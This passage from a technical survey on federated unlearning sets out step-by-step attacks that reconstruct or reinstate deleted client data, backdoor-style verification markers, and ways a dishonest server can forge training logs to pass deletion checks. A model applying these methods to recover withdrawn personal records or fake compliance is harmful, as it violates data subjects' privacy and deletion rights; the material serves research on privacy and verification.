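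The attacker has its own data, the model's architecture and the global models it receives from the server. It doesn't see other clients' updates or know which unlearning method the server uses, but it must know when a removal starts and ends. Servers often announce this, and Sheng and colleagues report that a client can also detect an unannounced removal from patterns in successive global models.

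The attacker first builds a membership test that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used:

1. It makes up records that the old global model classifies with high confidence, by changing feature values step by step.
2. It divides these records at random into a group that no simulated client will train on, a group for simulated clients who leave and a group for those who stay.
3. It simulates the whole federation on its own computer, including the removal, and keeps the models from before and after. It repeats this with new divisions.
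4. It trains a classifier to tell from the two models' outputs which group a record came from.

For example, if the old model gave a record a 95% probability of belonging to its class and the new model gave it 60%, the classifier would probably label the record as deleted. If both models gave it 95%, the classifier would probably label it as retained.

The test was right 62.5% to 80.4% of the time across four datasets and four unlearning methods. It was most accurate on every dataset when the server retrained from scratch, so more exact unlearning gave no protection against it.

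### From random guesses to plausible records

The membership test only works on a record that the attacker already has, so the attacker must also generate candidates. The attacker starts with random feature values, keeps the records that the old model classifies confidently, and from those selects the ones that the test labels as deleted.

Many of the records flagged as deleted will be false positives, because one model's output can dominate the test's result. The attacker therefore runs two more checks. It first feeds the old model's output into the test twice, in place of the old and new outputs. A deleted record should look retained, since the old model trained on it. The attacker then does the same with the new model's output, and the record should look as if it was never used for training. The attacker keeps only the records that pass all three checks.

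It refines the survivors by flipping individual features at random and keeping the changes that raise a score:

score = α × (old model's confidence) + β × (probability that the record was deleted) − γ × (similarity to the closest finished record)

The weights α, β and γ balance the parts. The last part stops the attacker from producing the same record repeatedly.

This search suits data with simple features. Sheng and colleagues ran the full attack on Location, where each record has 446 yes/no entries for places a person has visited, and on Purchase100, where each has 600 yes/no entries for products. For photographs, they ran only the membership test and assumed the attacker already had suitable images for its simulation.

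### What the attacker does with the records

In the anti-unlearning attack, the malicious client trains intensively on the reconstructed records and sends the updates for several rounds, so the global model relearns what it was meant to forget. This harms the people whose records the departed client withdrew. The departed client is unlikely to notice because it no longer takes part in training, and the server's operator may believe that the deletion request has been met.

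In the discrimination attack, the client makes the model worse on the reconstructed records while keeping it accurate on its own data:

attacker's loss = loss on its own data − λ × loss on the reconstructed records

Here λ sets the strength of the attack. If a hospital had withdrawn, the model would get worse for patients like that hospital's, including those at the hospitals that stayed.

The table shows accuracy on Purchase100. RobustFU is the defence against malicious deletion requests that came up as a possible answer to BadFU.

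| Unlearning method | Deleted data, after unlearning | Deleted data, after anti-unlearning attack | Deleted data, after discrimination attack | Test data, before and after discrimination attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 57.8% | 97.5% | 49.7% | 63.7% → 61.9% |
| FedEraser | 62.1% | 99.7% | 49.4% | 63.5% → 61.0% |
| RobustFU | 61.6% | 98.0% | 54.2% | 63.9% → 60.5% |

The discrimination attack is fairly mild. Across both datasets and five unlearning methods, it lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 12.7 points on the deleted data and by 1.3 to 3.4 points on the test data.

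The anti-unlearning figures look much stronger, but they don't show that the attacker recovered real people's records. An attacker that trained on any records the old model classified confidently would push the global model towards the old one, which had learned from the deleted data. Sheng and colleagues' simplest baseline chooses its records this way. Their full method beat it on both datasets, so the membership test does help, but invented records that resemble those of real shoppers might be enough to produce these results.

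The two measures of relearning are also hard to reconcile. After the anti-unlearning attack on the retrained Purchase100 model, a standard membership inference attack was right 59.7% of the time, up from 49.9%, and the model classified 97.5% of the deleted records correctly. If its test accuracy stayed near 63.7%, guessing "deleted record" whenever the model was right and "test record" otherwise would be correct about 67% of the time. So either test accuracy also rose, or the membership attack was weak and the 59.7% may understate how much the model had relearned.

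### Solving for the server's hidden totals

For a simpler kind of model, a client can calculate what was deleted instead of guessing. In *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, Quan, Wu and Montana (2026) use a large pretrained network, the encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. The encoder's parameters never change. The clients train only a small classifier on these features, using ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while keeping the weights small.

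Each client sends the server two totals over its records, and the server adds them up:

S = sum of (features × features), G = sum of (features × label)

S has an entry for every pair of features, and G has a column for every class. The classifier W then follows directly:

W = A⁻¹ × G, where A = S + γI

γI adds a small constant γ along the diagonal of S. To delete a record, the server subtracts the record's share from both totals. Subtraction works here, unlike in ordinary federated learning, because the encoder is fixed and no client's totals depend on another's. Quan and colleagues matched retraining to within a relative error of one in a billion.

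The server sends out a new classifier after every round of changes. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, September 2026) presents an attack on this design. In an example with one feature and one class, the hidden values are A = 20 and G = 10, so W = 0.5.

1. The attacker adds a record with feature 1 and asks to delete an invented one with feature −1, both with label 1. S changes by 1 − 1 = 0 and G by 1 − (−1) = 2.
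2. The server returns 12 / 20 = 0.6. The classifier rose by 0.1 when G rose by 2, so the attacker knows that A = 2 / 0.1 = 20 and G = 20 × 0.5 = 10. It then cancels its change.
3. Another client deletes a record with feature 2 and label 1. A falls by 4 to 16 and G by 2 to 8. The classifier is still 8 / 16 = 0.5.
4. The attacker repeats its probe. The server returns 10 / 16 = 0.625, which gives A = 2 / 0.125 = 16 and G = 8.
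5. Subtracting the two states gives 4 and 2, the deleted record's share. The attacker sends these to the server as an addition and so reverses the deletion.

The classifier did not change in step 3 because it already fitted the deleted record perfectly. A client that only watched would have learned nothing, so the attacker has to probe. The attacker doesn't need to know γ, which cancels when it subtracts the two values of A.

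If the other client deleted a single image, the recovered share of G has one non-zero column. The column's position gives the label, and its contents are the image's features. Quan and Montana trained decoders to turn such features back into pictures, but the pictures showed only coarse visual content. If a whole class or client was deleted, the attacker gets only sums over many records, though it can still add those sums back.

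### When the probes succeed

With many features, the attacker solves the same equation for a whole table of numbers:

A × (changes in the classifier) = (changes that the attacker made to G)

The attacker can determine A uniquely only if its changes cover every dimension of the feature space. If they miss even one direction, different values of A fit all the server's answers equally well. In the main experiments, the encoder produces 512 features, and each probe can cover up to ten dimensions because the data have ten classes. In the simulations, 51 probes covered 510 dimensions and always failed, while 52 always succeeded.

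A first attack needs 109 server responses: one for the baseline, 53 before the deletion (52 probes and a cancellation), one for the deletion itself, another 53 after it, and one for the replay. Quan and Montana simulated 50 clients with strongly non-IID shares of MNIST or CIFAR-10. All 2,220 attacks with invented records and high-precision classifiers recovered the hidden totals. In one test, honest clients deleted all ten MNIST classes one after another. Without an attack, accuracy fell to 9.82%, about the same as random guessing. When the attacker put each class back, accuracy stayed at 97.15%.

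The attack also requires that no other client change the totals during either series of probes, and that exactly one deletion occur between the two series. If several clients make changes between the series, the attacker recovers only their combined effect and can't tell who caused it. The attacker can't confirm that the totals are unchanged by checking that the classifier has returned to its old value, because different totals can produce the same classifier. These conditions seem plausible among a few hospitals that rarely change their data, but much less so in an app with constant additions and deletions. Quan and Montana leave simultaneous activity to future work.

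### Forged probes, genuine records and rounding

The probes with invented records are easy to spot. At the main setting, the largest message was about 298,000 times the size that 99% of honest messages stayed below. The attack still succeeded in a test on MNIST when the messages were shrunk to that limit, but the classifier then moved 149 times as much as the corresponding honest limit, which a server could also check.

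A second version of the attack uses only additions of the attacker's own records. In each data split, at least half of the 50 clients had features varied enough for this. The attacker needs more responses. With 52 additions on each side of the deletion, only 14 of 50 class-deletion attacks on MNIST succeeded, but all 50 succeeded with 104. The server's size limit flagged none of 520 additions on MNIST and 13 of 520 on CIFAR-10. These figures leave out the cancellations and the replay, and a server might flag as unusual a client that sends over 200 messages around a single deletion.

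Numerical precision matters more than message size. The server can send the classifier in 64-bit numbers, with about 16 significant digits, or 32-bit numbers, with about seven. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the label of a single deleted image.

| Probes | Dataset | 64-bit classifier | 32-bit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records | MNIST | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Invented records | CIFAR-10 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
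| Attacker's own records | MNIST | 500 of 500 | 49 of 500 |
| Attacker's own records | CIFAR-10 | 500 of 500 | 183 of 500 |

With its own records and a 32-bit classifier, the attacker did no better than chance on MNIST. The deleted share is a small difference between two large totals, so a rounding error that hardly affects the totals can hide one image's contribution. Rounding hides larger deletions less well. For a whole class, the error in the recovered share of G was only 1.3% on MNIST and 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The attacker's success with single images on CIFAR-10 also varied from 12% to 100% between data splits, so a server can't rely on rounding alone as a defence.

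### What a curious server can do with the difference

A server is better placed than any client to reconstruct deleted data, because it normally receives each client's updates separately. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, study a server that follows the protocol but keeps records. It combines a client's updates from before the deletion and subtracts the combined updates from afterwards to estimate the deleted data's gradient. It then adjusts an artificial image until that image produces a gradient in the same direction. With eight CIFAR-10 images per client and one of them deleted, the reconstructed images were recognisable. When each client had 256 images and the server retrained from scratch, only one of the four images shown came out clearly. Retraining therefore gave some protection against inversion, although it leaked the most to Sheng and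 colleagues' membership test. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the unlearning method, and neither does *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which also reconstructs deleted data.

The server may want to infer only the label of the deleted data, which in a medical federation could be a patient's diagnosis. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, August 2025) estimates how much the deletion changed the part of the model's output layer that belongs to each class. A class that changed unusually much is probably the deleted one. In simulations with ten clients and IID data, one client deleted 1% of its records, all from one class. A server that knew that only one class was involved named it correctly in 77% to 93% of tests. The results for a server that doesn't know the number of classes are doubtful. Such a server is supposed to flag every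 class whose change is more than two standard deviations above the average. With ten classes, at most one can be that far above it, yet the paper reports 100% success in identifying three deleted classes at once.

### Defences and what they cost

Zhou and Zhu tested their own attack on CIFAR-10 against two defences that clients apply to their updates. Gradient pruning removes the smallest values, and gradient perturbation adds random noise. The model was 84.10% accurate without a defence. Pruning 60% of the values hid the deleted images but lowered accuracy to 72.27%, and adding enough noise to hide them lowered it to 76.43%. Losing 8 to 12 points of accuracy is a lot to protect a few deleted images, and the attacker in these tests didn't adapt to either defence. Wang, Tang and colleagues leave defences against label inference to future work.

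Rounding the ridge classifier to 32 bits, by comparison, changed none of 10,000 test predictions on either dataset, though it protects mainly single records. Quan and Montana haven't tested the other defences they propose against probing. If the server checked that a client owns the records it adds or deletes, it would stop invented probes and the unauthorised replay of someone else's data. Rejecting duplicates would also stop the tested version of the attack that uses the attacker's own records, because those records were already in the server's totals.

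Neither check stops a client from adding genuinely new records and learning from the server's responses. To limit that, the server could respond less often, combine several clients' changes before responding, publish only part of the classifier or add noise. Combining changes looks the most promising to me because it breaks the quiet interval and would also blur the before-and-after difference that Sheng and colleagues' attacker relies on. However, people would wait longer for their deletions to take effect.

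The checks on ownership and duplicates are difficult because the server sees totals, not individual records. Quan and colleagues also offer optional secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' messages. Without it, a server running their protocol can read an image's label and features directly from a request to delete that one image. However, secure aggregation also prevents the server from telling which client sent a suspicious probe, and it hides nothing when only one client has a request in that round, because the sum is then that client's message.

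## Checking a server's claim with planted markers (VeriFi)

Removing a client's data can change the model in ways that reveal too much about that data. A departing client may also be unable to tell whether the server removed its data, because it sees the models but not the procedure that produced them. A new global model looks much the same to the client whether the server retrained for hours or ran a few ordinary rounds.

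### What a server saves by doing nothing

In *VERIFI*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used simulations on CIFAR-10 to measure how much time and accuracy are lost by actually removing a client's contribution. Retraining from scratch took 8,158 seconds and left the global model 4.17 points less accurate at the end of the run. Adding noise to hide the client's contribution took 17 seconds but lowered accuracy by 6.26 points. A server that does nothing avoids these losses and keeps whatever the model learned from the client.

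Nguyen and colleagues warn that a server may omit, delay or ignore requests. It might also remove only part of a client's contribution, such as the latest updates. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) considers a provider that knows who asked it to delete which samples, and that passes the user's check with fine-tuning that takes little compute instead of complying. Delay is the hardest of these to call cheating, because the GDPR gives an organisation a month to act, or up to three for complex requests, and a federation can run many rounds in that time.

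Gao and colleagues argue that a departing client should have a "right to verify" as well as a right to be forgotten. Article 17 doesn't include a right to verify, so a client would have one only if the federation agreed to it.

The simplest check is to test the new model on the client's own data. On CIFAR-10, the global model classified 87% of a client's images correctly if the client stayed to the end, and 85% if it left and the server did nothing. As with the digit zero in the test by Huang, Wu and colleagues, high accuracy proves little here, because the clients had equal random shares of the same dataset, though Gao and colleagues conclude that the model still remembers the data and that active unlearning is necessary. A membership inference attack didn't help either, since it flagged about as many of the client's records after retraining as when the client had never left, and sometimes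 more.

### Announce, mark, unlearn, check

VeriFi, the framework in the 2022 paper, has the client plant something in the model that should disappear if the server unlearns:

1. The client tells the server that it is leaving.
2. It trains its local model on a marker and sends the update as usual.
3. It tells the server that marking is complete, and the server unlearns the client's contribution.
4. The client tests each new global model on the marker for an agreed number of rounds.
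5. If the score has changed enough since the marking round, the client leaves satisfied. Otherwise it leaves "with distrust".

The verdict depends on a threshold δ:

score at marking − score after unlearning ≥ δ

If the marker is a set of altered photographs that the model calls "aeroplane" 85% of the time after marking and 5% of the time after unlearning, the score has changed by 80 points, and a client with a threshold δ of 50 points would accept the server's claim. The paper's lists of settings give no value for δ. The experiments report how much each score changed but not how often a client would have reached the wrong verdict.

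The CIFAR-10 simulation ran for 200 rounds with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The departing client planted its markers in round 110, the server unlearned in round 120, and the client monitored the model until the end. Clients that leave before round 40 get no unlearning, because Gao and colleagues expect later training to overwrite what the model learned that early. Monitoring for longer makes the client more certain of the result, but it also lets the client download more models than it is entitled to.

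VeriFi assumes that the server is trusted and actually has an unlearning method. Most of the experiments therefore compare honest removals that differ in quality, and none includes a server that lies about what it did. The protocol would also make lying easier, because the client announces its departure just before it sends the marker, so the server knows which update to inspect.

### Five kinds of marker

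Gao and colleagues propose two markers that a client takes from its own data. One, "forgettable memory", uses the samples whose loss varies most from round to round, which are usually the client's hardest and most distinctive ones. The client trains on them until their loss is steady. If the server unlearns the client's data, the loss should start to vary again.

For the "erroneous memory" marker, the client takes the samples with the highest loss and keeps those from the most common class among them. On MNIST, these might be sevens that the model often misclassifies as twos. The client relabels them all "2" and trains on them, which lowers their loss under the false label, and unlearning should raise that loss again.

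The other three markers come from earlier work:

- **Backdoor:** the client plants a backdoor with a small patch as the trigger and later measures its success rate. On CIFAR-10 it put the patch on 30% of its data, about 150 images.
- **Embedded bits:** the client trains its model so that 64 chosen bits can be read out of the parameters of one layer. It later counts how many still match. By chance, about half would.
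- **Boundary samples:** the client alters images so that the model can barely decide between two classes, then trains the model to classify them correctly. Unlearning should bring the mistakes back.

### What the 35 combinations showed

Gao and colleagues combined the five markers with seven unlearning methods. Two retrain the model, either from scratch or from a stored earlier version. Three subtract the departing client's past updates or estimates of them, and one of these is based on FedEraser. Another adds noise, and the last, their own "scale-to-unlearn", shrinks the departing client's update and strengthens the others'.

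The experiments used seven datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, spoken commands, skin lesions, chest X-rays, faces and a small part of ImageNet. The models were three image networks and a recurrent network for the audio.

Without markers, the client could reliably detect unlearning only when the server retrained from scratch or added noise. This was true for all four measures the client used on its own data. Splitting the data unevenly among the clients made little difference. The table shows what each marker added.

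| Marker | Removals it detected or missed | Accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous memory | Detected both kinds of retraining, noise and scaling on all seven datasets | 2.82 points |
| Forgettable memory | Mostly similar, but missed scaling and retraining from a stored model on MNIST | 2.73 points |
| Embedded bits | Missed noise | 1.64 points |
| Boundary samples | Detected only retraining from scratch and noise | 1.54 points |
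| Backdoor | Could not be planted on the four datasets with larger images | 0.53 points |

A client that relied on boundary samples would wrongly distrust a server that had honestly used scaling, and one that relied on embedded bits would wrongly distrust a server that had honestly added noise.

Gao and colleagues call their two markers "non-invasive" because they need no outside data and no control over training, and *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (2023) repeats the classification. But these two markers reduce accuracy the most, and one of them, erroneous memory, involves deliberately training the shared model on wrong labels, which is hard to reconcile with the name. Gao and colleagues describe the losses as tolerable, but each run had only one departing client. If ten clients left in a year and each departure lowered accuracy by two or three points, the federation might not find the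 losses tolerable.

None of the markers changed much after the three subtraction methods. Either those methods left the client's influence in place or the markers did not detect its removal. Gao and colleagues conclude that the methods are weak, but their reasoning is partly circular. They assume that a good marker should rank scaling above subtraction, then use the marker that does this best to confirm the ranking.

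### What a disappearing marker proves

The results for retraining probably look better than they should. The server goes back to the untrained starting model, and Gao and colleagues compare the score in the marking round with the score in the unlearning round, when retraining has barely begun. A model at that stage would misclassify almost anything, marked or not. The bit-matching results are consistent with this, since 48.44% of the embedded bits (31 of 64) matched after retraining under each of three different aggregation rules. Three separately trained models could agree by coincidence, but the results would necessarily be identical if the client had tested the same starting model each time.

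This also weakens the evidence that markers represent the client's other data. Gao and colleagues found that scores on the markers and on the departing data rose and fell together, but they measured this around the time of retraining, when both would fall sharply anyway.

Scale-to-unlearn raises a different doubt. To strengthen the other clients' updates, the server replaces each of them with a step back to the global model from round 40, which it has stored. If the departing client is one of the ten in that round, its own update counts for a tenth of its usual weight. On the CIFAR-10 settings, the formula then gives roughly:

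new model = 0.9 × model from round 40 + 0.1 × model from round 120

The client planted its marker in round 110, so the model from round 40 doesn't contain it, but that model does contain everything the client contributed in the first 40 rounds. The marker can therefore vanish almost completely while the influence of the client's earlier training survives. A marker planted as the client leaves tests only whether the server removed recent training, but the client wants to know whether the server removed all of it. A dishonest server could exploit this.

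Gao and colleagues also tested an attack in which another participant stores an old global model and uploads it after the unlearning, bringing back what the server removed. When the stored model came from the marking stage, the embedded bits reappeared, so a client that was still watching would notice. When it came from another stage, the match didn't change and the client would leave without noticing. They acknowledge that VeriFi detects this kind of deception only some of the time, and suggest also comparing the models of neighbouring rounds, since an old model should stand out.

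### Markers fade without unlearning

Once the client has marked the model, nobody trains on the marker again. The other clients keep adjusting the same parameters to fit their own data, which gradually erases the marker. An erroneous-memory marker should fade even faster, because other clients hold correctly labelled sevens that contradict it.

Suppose each ordinary round removes a tenth of a marker's remaining effect, and the client accepts the server's claim once half of the original effect has gone. After seven rounds, 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 of the effect remains, so a server that has made no attempt to unlearn would pass.

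On CIFAR-10, the backdoor marker worked on 84.8% of patched images around the marking round. In a run without any unlearning, it worked on only 30.4% at the end of training. The three subtraction methods ended at 30.2%, 30.4% and 30.2%, so a client that checked at that point couldn't have told whether the server had used one of them or ignored the request.

Better statistics don't solve this problem. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes how Sommer and colleagues turned backdoor checks of centrally trained models into a hypothesis test, which gives the verdict a known probability of error. In a simple version, a client queries the model with 20 patched images. If the server has removed the backdoor, each image has at most a one in ten chance of getting the false label. The client complains if seven or more images get that label, and would wrongly accuse an honest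 server about once in 400 tests. A backdoor that still works 85% of the time would almost always trigger a complaint. But if it works only 30% of the time, the client clears a server that removed nothing in about 61% of tests.

The CIFAR-10 schedule leaves ten rounds between marking and unlearning, enough for a client to measure how fast the marker fades on its own. A sudden drop in the unlearning round would then be stronger evidence of unlearning than a low score 80 rounds later. VeriFi's rule compares each score only with the one from the marking round, so it doesn't distinguish a slow decline from a sudden drop. A dishonest server would therefore benefit from delaying the removal.

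In tests with the backdoor, marking worked less well the later it happened, because a model that has settled is harder to change. The change after unlearning also shrank as the number of clients training in each round rose from two to ten to 20. A phone among thousands in a round would be very unlikely to leave a visible mark.

### A marker is a small poisoning

A client that plants a backdoor marker does what a poisoning attacker does, so defences against poisoning tend to remove the marker too. Gao and colleagues tested three markers on CIFAR-10 with different aggregation rules. The table gives the score before and after retraining from scratch.

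| Marker | Plain average | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (success on patched images) | 84.8% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% | 9.8% → 0% |
| Embedded bits (share that match) | 71.88% → 48.44% | 39.06% → 48.44% | 40.62% → 48.44% |
| Erroneous memory (loss) | 12.3 → 28.1 | 14.61 → 25.69 | 12.14 → 27.09 |

With Krum or the median, the backdoor barely reached the global model, so unlearning had almost nothing to remove. The model didn't learn the embedded bits either. Fewer than half matched before unlearning, and slightly more matched afterwards. Gao and colleagues still report a difference of 9.38 points with Krum because they ignore the direction of the change. A client that did the same could mistake this noise for forgetting.

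The erroneous-memory marker survived robust aggregation much better, probably because it strengthens a mistake the model already makes, so the update carrying it doesn't stand out. That would also be a drawback, because a model that had never seen the client's data might make the same mistake. The losses are also puzzlingly large. A model that guessed evenly among ten classes would have a loss of about 2.3 per image, so either the figures are totals over several images or the model is confidently wrong.

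If the server uses a plain average, the backdoor stays in everyone's model. On MNIST, it still worked on 58% of patched images at the end of training without unlearning, and on 56% to 59% after the subtraction methods. Krum and the median remove this risk along with the client's means of checking. Gao and colleagues rank the backdoor last among their markers, partly for this reason.

A federation that allows backdoor markers has to accept updates that it would otherwise treat as attacks. If the server finds a backdoor, it can't easily tell whether a departing client planted it as a marker or a BadFU attacker planted it, and an attacker could claim that its backdoor was a marker. A client might also plant a marker and then withdraw its deletion request. Anyone else who discovered the trigger could use it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that malicious verifiers could misuse such tests to tamper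 with the model or extract private information.

### Later markers and their critics

Most later designs are for centrally trained models. *Really Unlearned?* argues that a backdoor check lets the provider know in advance what the model should answer after unlearning. It instead uses pairs of samples, where the user alters one so that training on it changes how the model classifies the other. After asking the provider to delete the altered sample, the user queries the other one, whose predicted label should change.

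The pairs can show whether the provider deleted one particular sample, which checks that use a group of marked samples usually can't. But the user has to upload a substantial amount of extra data that it doesn't want deleted, according to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

DuplexGuard, another design in the survey, uses a backdoor that appears after deletion instead of disappearing. The user's data contains one set of samples that carries the backdoor and another that keeps it hidden, so the backdoor becomes active only once the provider has deleted the second set. BadFU uses the same mechanism as an attack, but here the active backdoor is evidence of the deletion. This is better evidence than a backdoor disappearing, because ordinary fading is unlikely to activate one. However, a provider that complies ends up with a working backdoor in its model.

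The survey also covers a marker for federated learning by Tam and colleagues, which uses adversarial noise to check whether the model has forgotten data from a particular domain. The check requires the model's parameters, which is a drawback for users of an online service but hardly matters for a federated client, which receives the whole model anyway.

The sources disagree about how well backdoor checks work when the server tries to remove backdoors from its model. *TruVRF* (2024) reports that the checks become less accurate once the server uses a defence such as Neural Cleanse, and predicts that defences applied during training will defeat them. Xue and colleagues describe the version with a hypothesis test as robust against the best backdoor defences, but they also list sensitivity to such defences as a general weakness of planted markers. VeriFi's results with Krum and the median support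 the more sceptical view for federated learning, at least when the marker is a plain patch.

Xue and colleagues also point out that planted markers come with no formal guarantee, so their results are evidence, not proof. A client also has to plant its marker before the removal. In VeriFi, it can do this after deciding to leave, but not once it has left. Planted markers do need little computation, scale well and work with any unlearning method.

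*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) tests PEV, the most direct successor to VeriFi, with 100 simulated clients. Each client embeds a "gradient fingerprint", a slight disturbance in its updates, during normal training and not just when it leaves, so in principle the fingerprint could cover more of the client's history than VeriFi's late marker. After unlearning, the client measures the fingerprint's remaining influence and accepts the removal if it is below a threshold. PEV took 993 seconds to remove a client on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,329 for VeriFi and 1,807 for retraining. On handwritten characters, it was about three times as fast as retraining.

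There is much less evidence that the check works. Goswami and colleagues report that every client found its fingerprint gone, but they tested only actual removals, so a check that always returned "removed" would have scored just as well. They don't report what happens when the server skips the unlearning, or how much of the fingerprint ordinary training would have erased anyway. PEV also adds noise to the model during unlearning, which could hide a fingerprint without removing the client's influence. Goswami and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic assurances for adversarial settings. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) takes this approach, with devices checking the server's result against hashes instead of looking for a marker.

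## Servers that pass a deletion check without forgetting

A client can use a planted marker to test how the new model behaves. If it doubts the result, it could also ask for a record of the retraining and rerun the steps. A dishonest operator can sometimes pass either check without forgetting much. The evidence comes from ordinary machine learning, where one provider holds all the data and trains the model itself. A federated server holds no data that it could use to cheat, so these results only partly apply.

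### Two ways to check a deletion

In a behaviour check, the client queries the new model with its deleted data or a marker, as in VeriFi and in Sommer and colleagues' backdoor test.

In a re-running check, the provider hands over a log of the retraining. For each step, the log contains the model's parameters, the settings and the minibatch, which is the small group of records used in that step. A verifier starts from one logged model, repeats the step on the logged minibatch and compares the result with the next logged model. The log passes if two conditions hold at every step:

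- The re-run model is no further than a tolerance ε from the logged one.
- The minibatch contains no deleted record.

The tolerance is needed because honest re-runs rarely match to the last digit. Graphics cards add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order.

### Two histories for one model

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe how a provider could pass the re-running check without retraining, which they call forging. The provider keeps the model and changes the log, replacing each minibatch that contains a deleted record with one that doesn't but would have changed the model in almost the same way.

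Suppose the model is a single number starting at 0, and the provider holds the records 2, 3, 5 and 6. Each step moves the model halfway towards the average of two records. The provider alternates between the minibatches {2, 6} and {3, 5}, which both average 4, so the model goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5 and settles at 4. The owner of the 6 then asks the provider to delete it. The provider leaves the model unchanged and replaces every {2, 6} in the training log with {3, 5}. The verifier re-runs every step, gets the same values and finds no 6 in the log. Retraining on 2, 3 and 5 would have produced a model that settled around 3.33.

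The value 4 can therefore come from training with the 6 or without it. If unlearning only requires parameters that training without the deleted data could have produced, the provider in this example has unlearned the 6 without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no definition based on the final weights can work, which undermines methods justified by how close their result is to a retrained model.

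Defining exact unlearning as a match between distributions avoids part of this problem, because the definition describes what a procedure produces over many runs. But a client receives one model from one run and can't tell from it which procedure the provider used. Thudi and colleagues also argue that a provider could imitate the whole distribution by choosing its forged minibatches with the right frequencies. In their view, unlearning is a property of the algorithm, and the provider has to show that it ran that algorithm.

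A training log alone doesn't show that a provider has deleted data. The idea of logging training steps comes from proof of learning, a defence against model theft. A thief has only the finished model and would have to invent a plausible training history, but a provider faking a deletion already has the true history and needs to alter only the steps that used the data it was asked to delete.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, a small image network, with MNIST. For a step that had used a deleted image, they drew random minibatches from the remaining images and kept the one that brought the model closest to the next logged model. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the forger could choose from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set. Larger minibatches helped because the average of many images varies less between draws.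 Thudi and colleagues forged individual steps at different stages of training, not a complete log.

The errors look small partly because the check measures them after the learning rate has scaled the gradients. A learning rate of 0.01 shrinks any difference between two minibatches' gradients a hundredfold. Dividing the error by the step's length would better measure how good the forgery was.

### Retraining on lookalikes

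*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* presents two further methods. In one, which I'll call lookalike retraining, the provider actually retrains from scratch. It draws each minibatch from the full data, including deleted records, then replaces each deleted record with the most similar remaining record of the same class. In a variant, it tries 50 random minibatches of remaining data and uses the one whose gradient is closest to the original minibatch's.

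The provider logs exactly what it did, so the re-running check finds no error even at a tolerance of zero. The method also passes the backdoor test. The lookalike for a patched frog falsely labelled "aeroplane" is a real aeroplane, so the model is never trained on the patch. The drawback for the provider is that the method takes slightly longer than honest retraining.

The theoretical guarantee concerns how well the lookalike-trained model fits all the data, including the deleted records:

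average squared gradient on all the data ≤ (starting loss − final loss) / (γT) + (γL/2) × (G² + pB²) + (1 − γL) × pGB

Here γ is the learning rate, T the number of steps and L a limit on how quickly gradients change as the model changes. G is the largest gradient a single record can have, and B limits how far a lookalike's gradient can be from the original's. The chance that a minibatch contains a deleted record is p. A small left-hand side means that further training on the full data would barely move the model. The first term shrinks with longer training and the second with a lower learning rate, but the third remains as long as the lookalikes are imperfect.

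This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With minibatches of 128, deleting 2% of the data gives p = 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92, and deleting 10% makes p nearly 1, so the third term is close to GB. Since the squared gradient can never exceed G² anyway, the bound is then informative only if B is well below G, and the paper estimates neither. The paper also doesn't compare the result with honest retraining, which might fit the deleted data just as well when they resemble the rest.

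The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with a smaller test on 200 classes from ImageNet. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. For the first column, the provider had to delete a random 10% of the training images. The last row shows the paper's other method, log forging.

| Model | F1 score on deleted images | Membership attack (50 is guessing) | Backdoor marker's success rate |
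|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | 100.0 | 72.6 | 93.3% |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | 49.0 | 11.8% |
| Lookalike retraining | 83.1 | 48.9 | 12.9% |
| Log forging | 100.0 | 72.4 | 91.4% |

Lookalike retraining is indistinguishable from honest retraining on every measure in the table. That is why it passes the checks, but it also means there is little evidence that the model remembers the deleted data. The paper's main table seems to show some evidence on MNIST, where the variant with random minibatches scores 98.17 on deleted images and honest retraining scores 96.43. However, the complete table in the appendix gives the variant 96.36 in the same setting.

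The method showed a benefit in a second set of tests, where the deleted data contained most of some classes and little of others. On CIFAR-10, honest retraining scored 65.2 on the test images, the random-minibatch variant 76.5 and nearest neighbours 67.3. On the deleted images, all three scored between 24 and 26, with a spread between runs of about seven points or more. The method therefore improved performance on the test images without clearly making the model remember more of the deleted ones. The improvement probably comes from selecting more images from the classes that have become rare, which an honest provider could also do by sampling those classes more often.

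Lookalike retraining therefore shows that a log can't reveal biased minibatch selection, but it doesn't show that the provider retains much of the deleted records' influence this way. The provider is still at fault, because it has to keep the deleted records to find their lookalikes. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting minibatches with publicly verifiable randomness instead of letting the provider choose them, though a near-duplicate of a deleted record could still take its place.

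### Rewriting the old log

Log forging keeps far more and costs less. It builds on Thudi and colleagues' attack, which leaves every logged model unchanged. A verifier who had seen an earlier log would notice that. The provider instead goes through the log of the original training and changes each step separately:

1. If the minibatch contains no deleted record, the provider keeps it and nudges the logged model with a tiny training step on one random remaining record.
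2. If it contains a deleted record, the provider swaps in lookalikes and recomputes that one step from the old logged model.

No step depends on the new version of the previous step, so the provider can work on many steps at once. The final model differs from the original by at most one small change, which is why it behaves like the original in the table.

The saving depends on how much data the provider has to delete. As a share of the cost of retraining, log forging costs

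p/P + (1 − p)/(mP)

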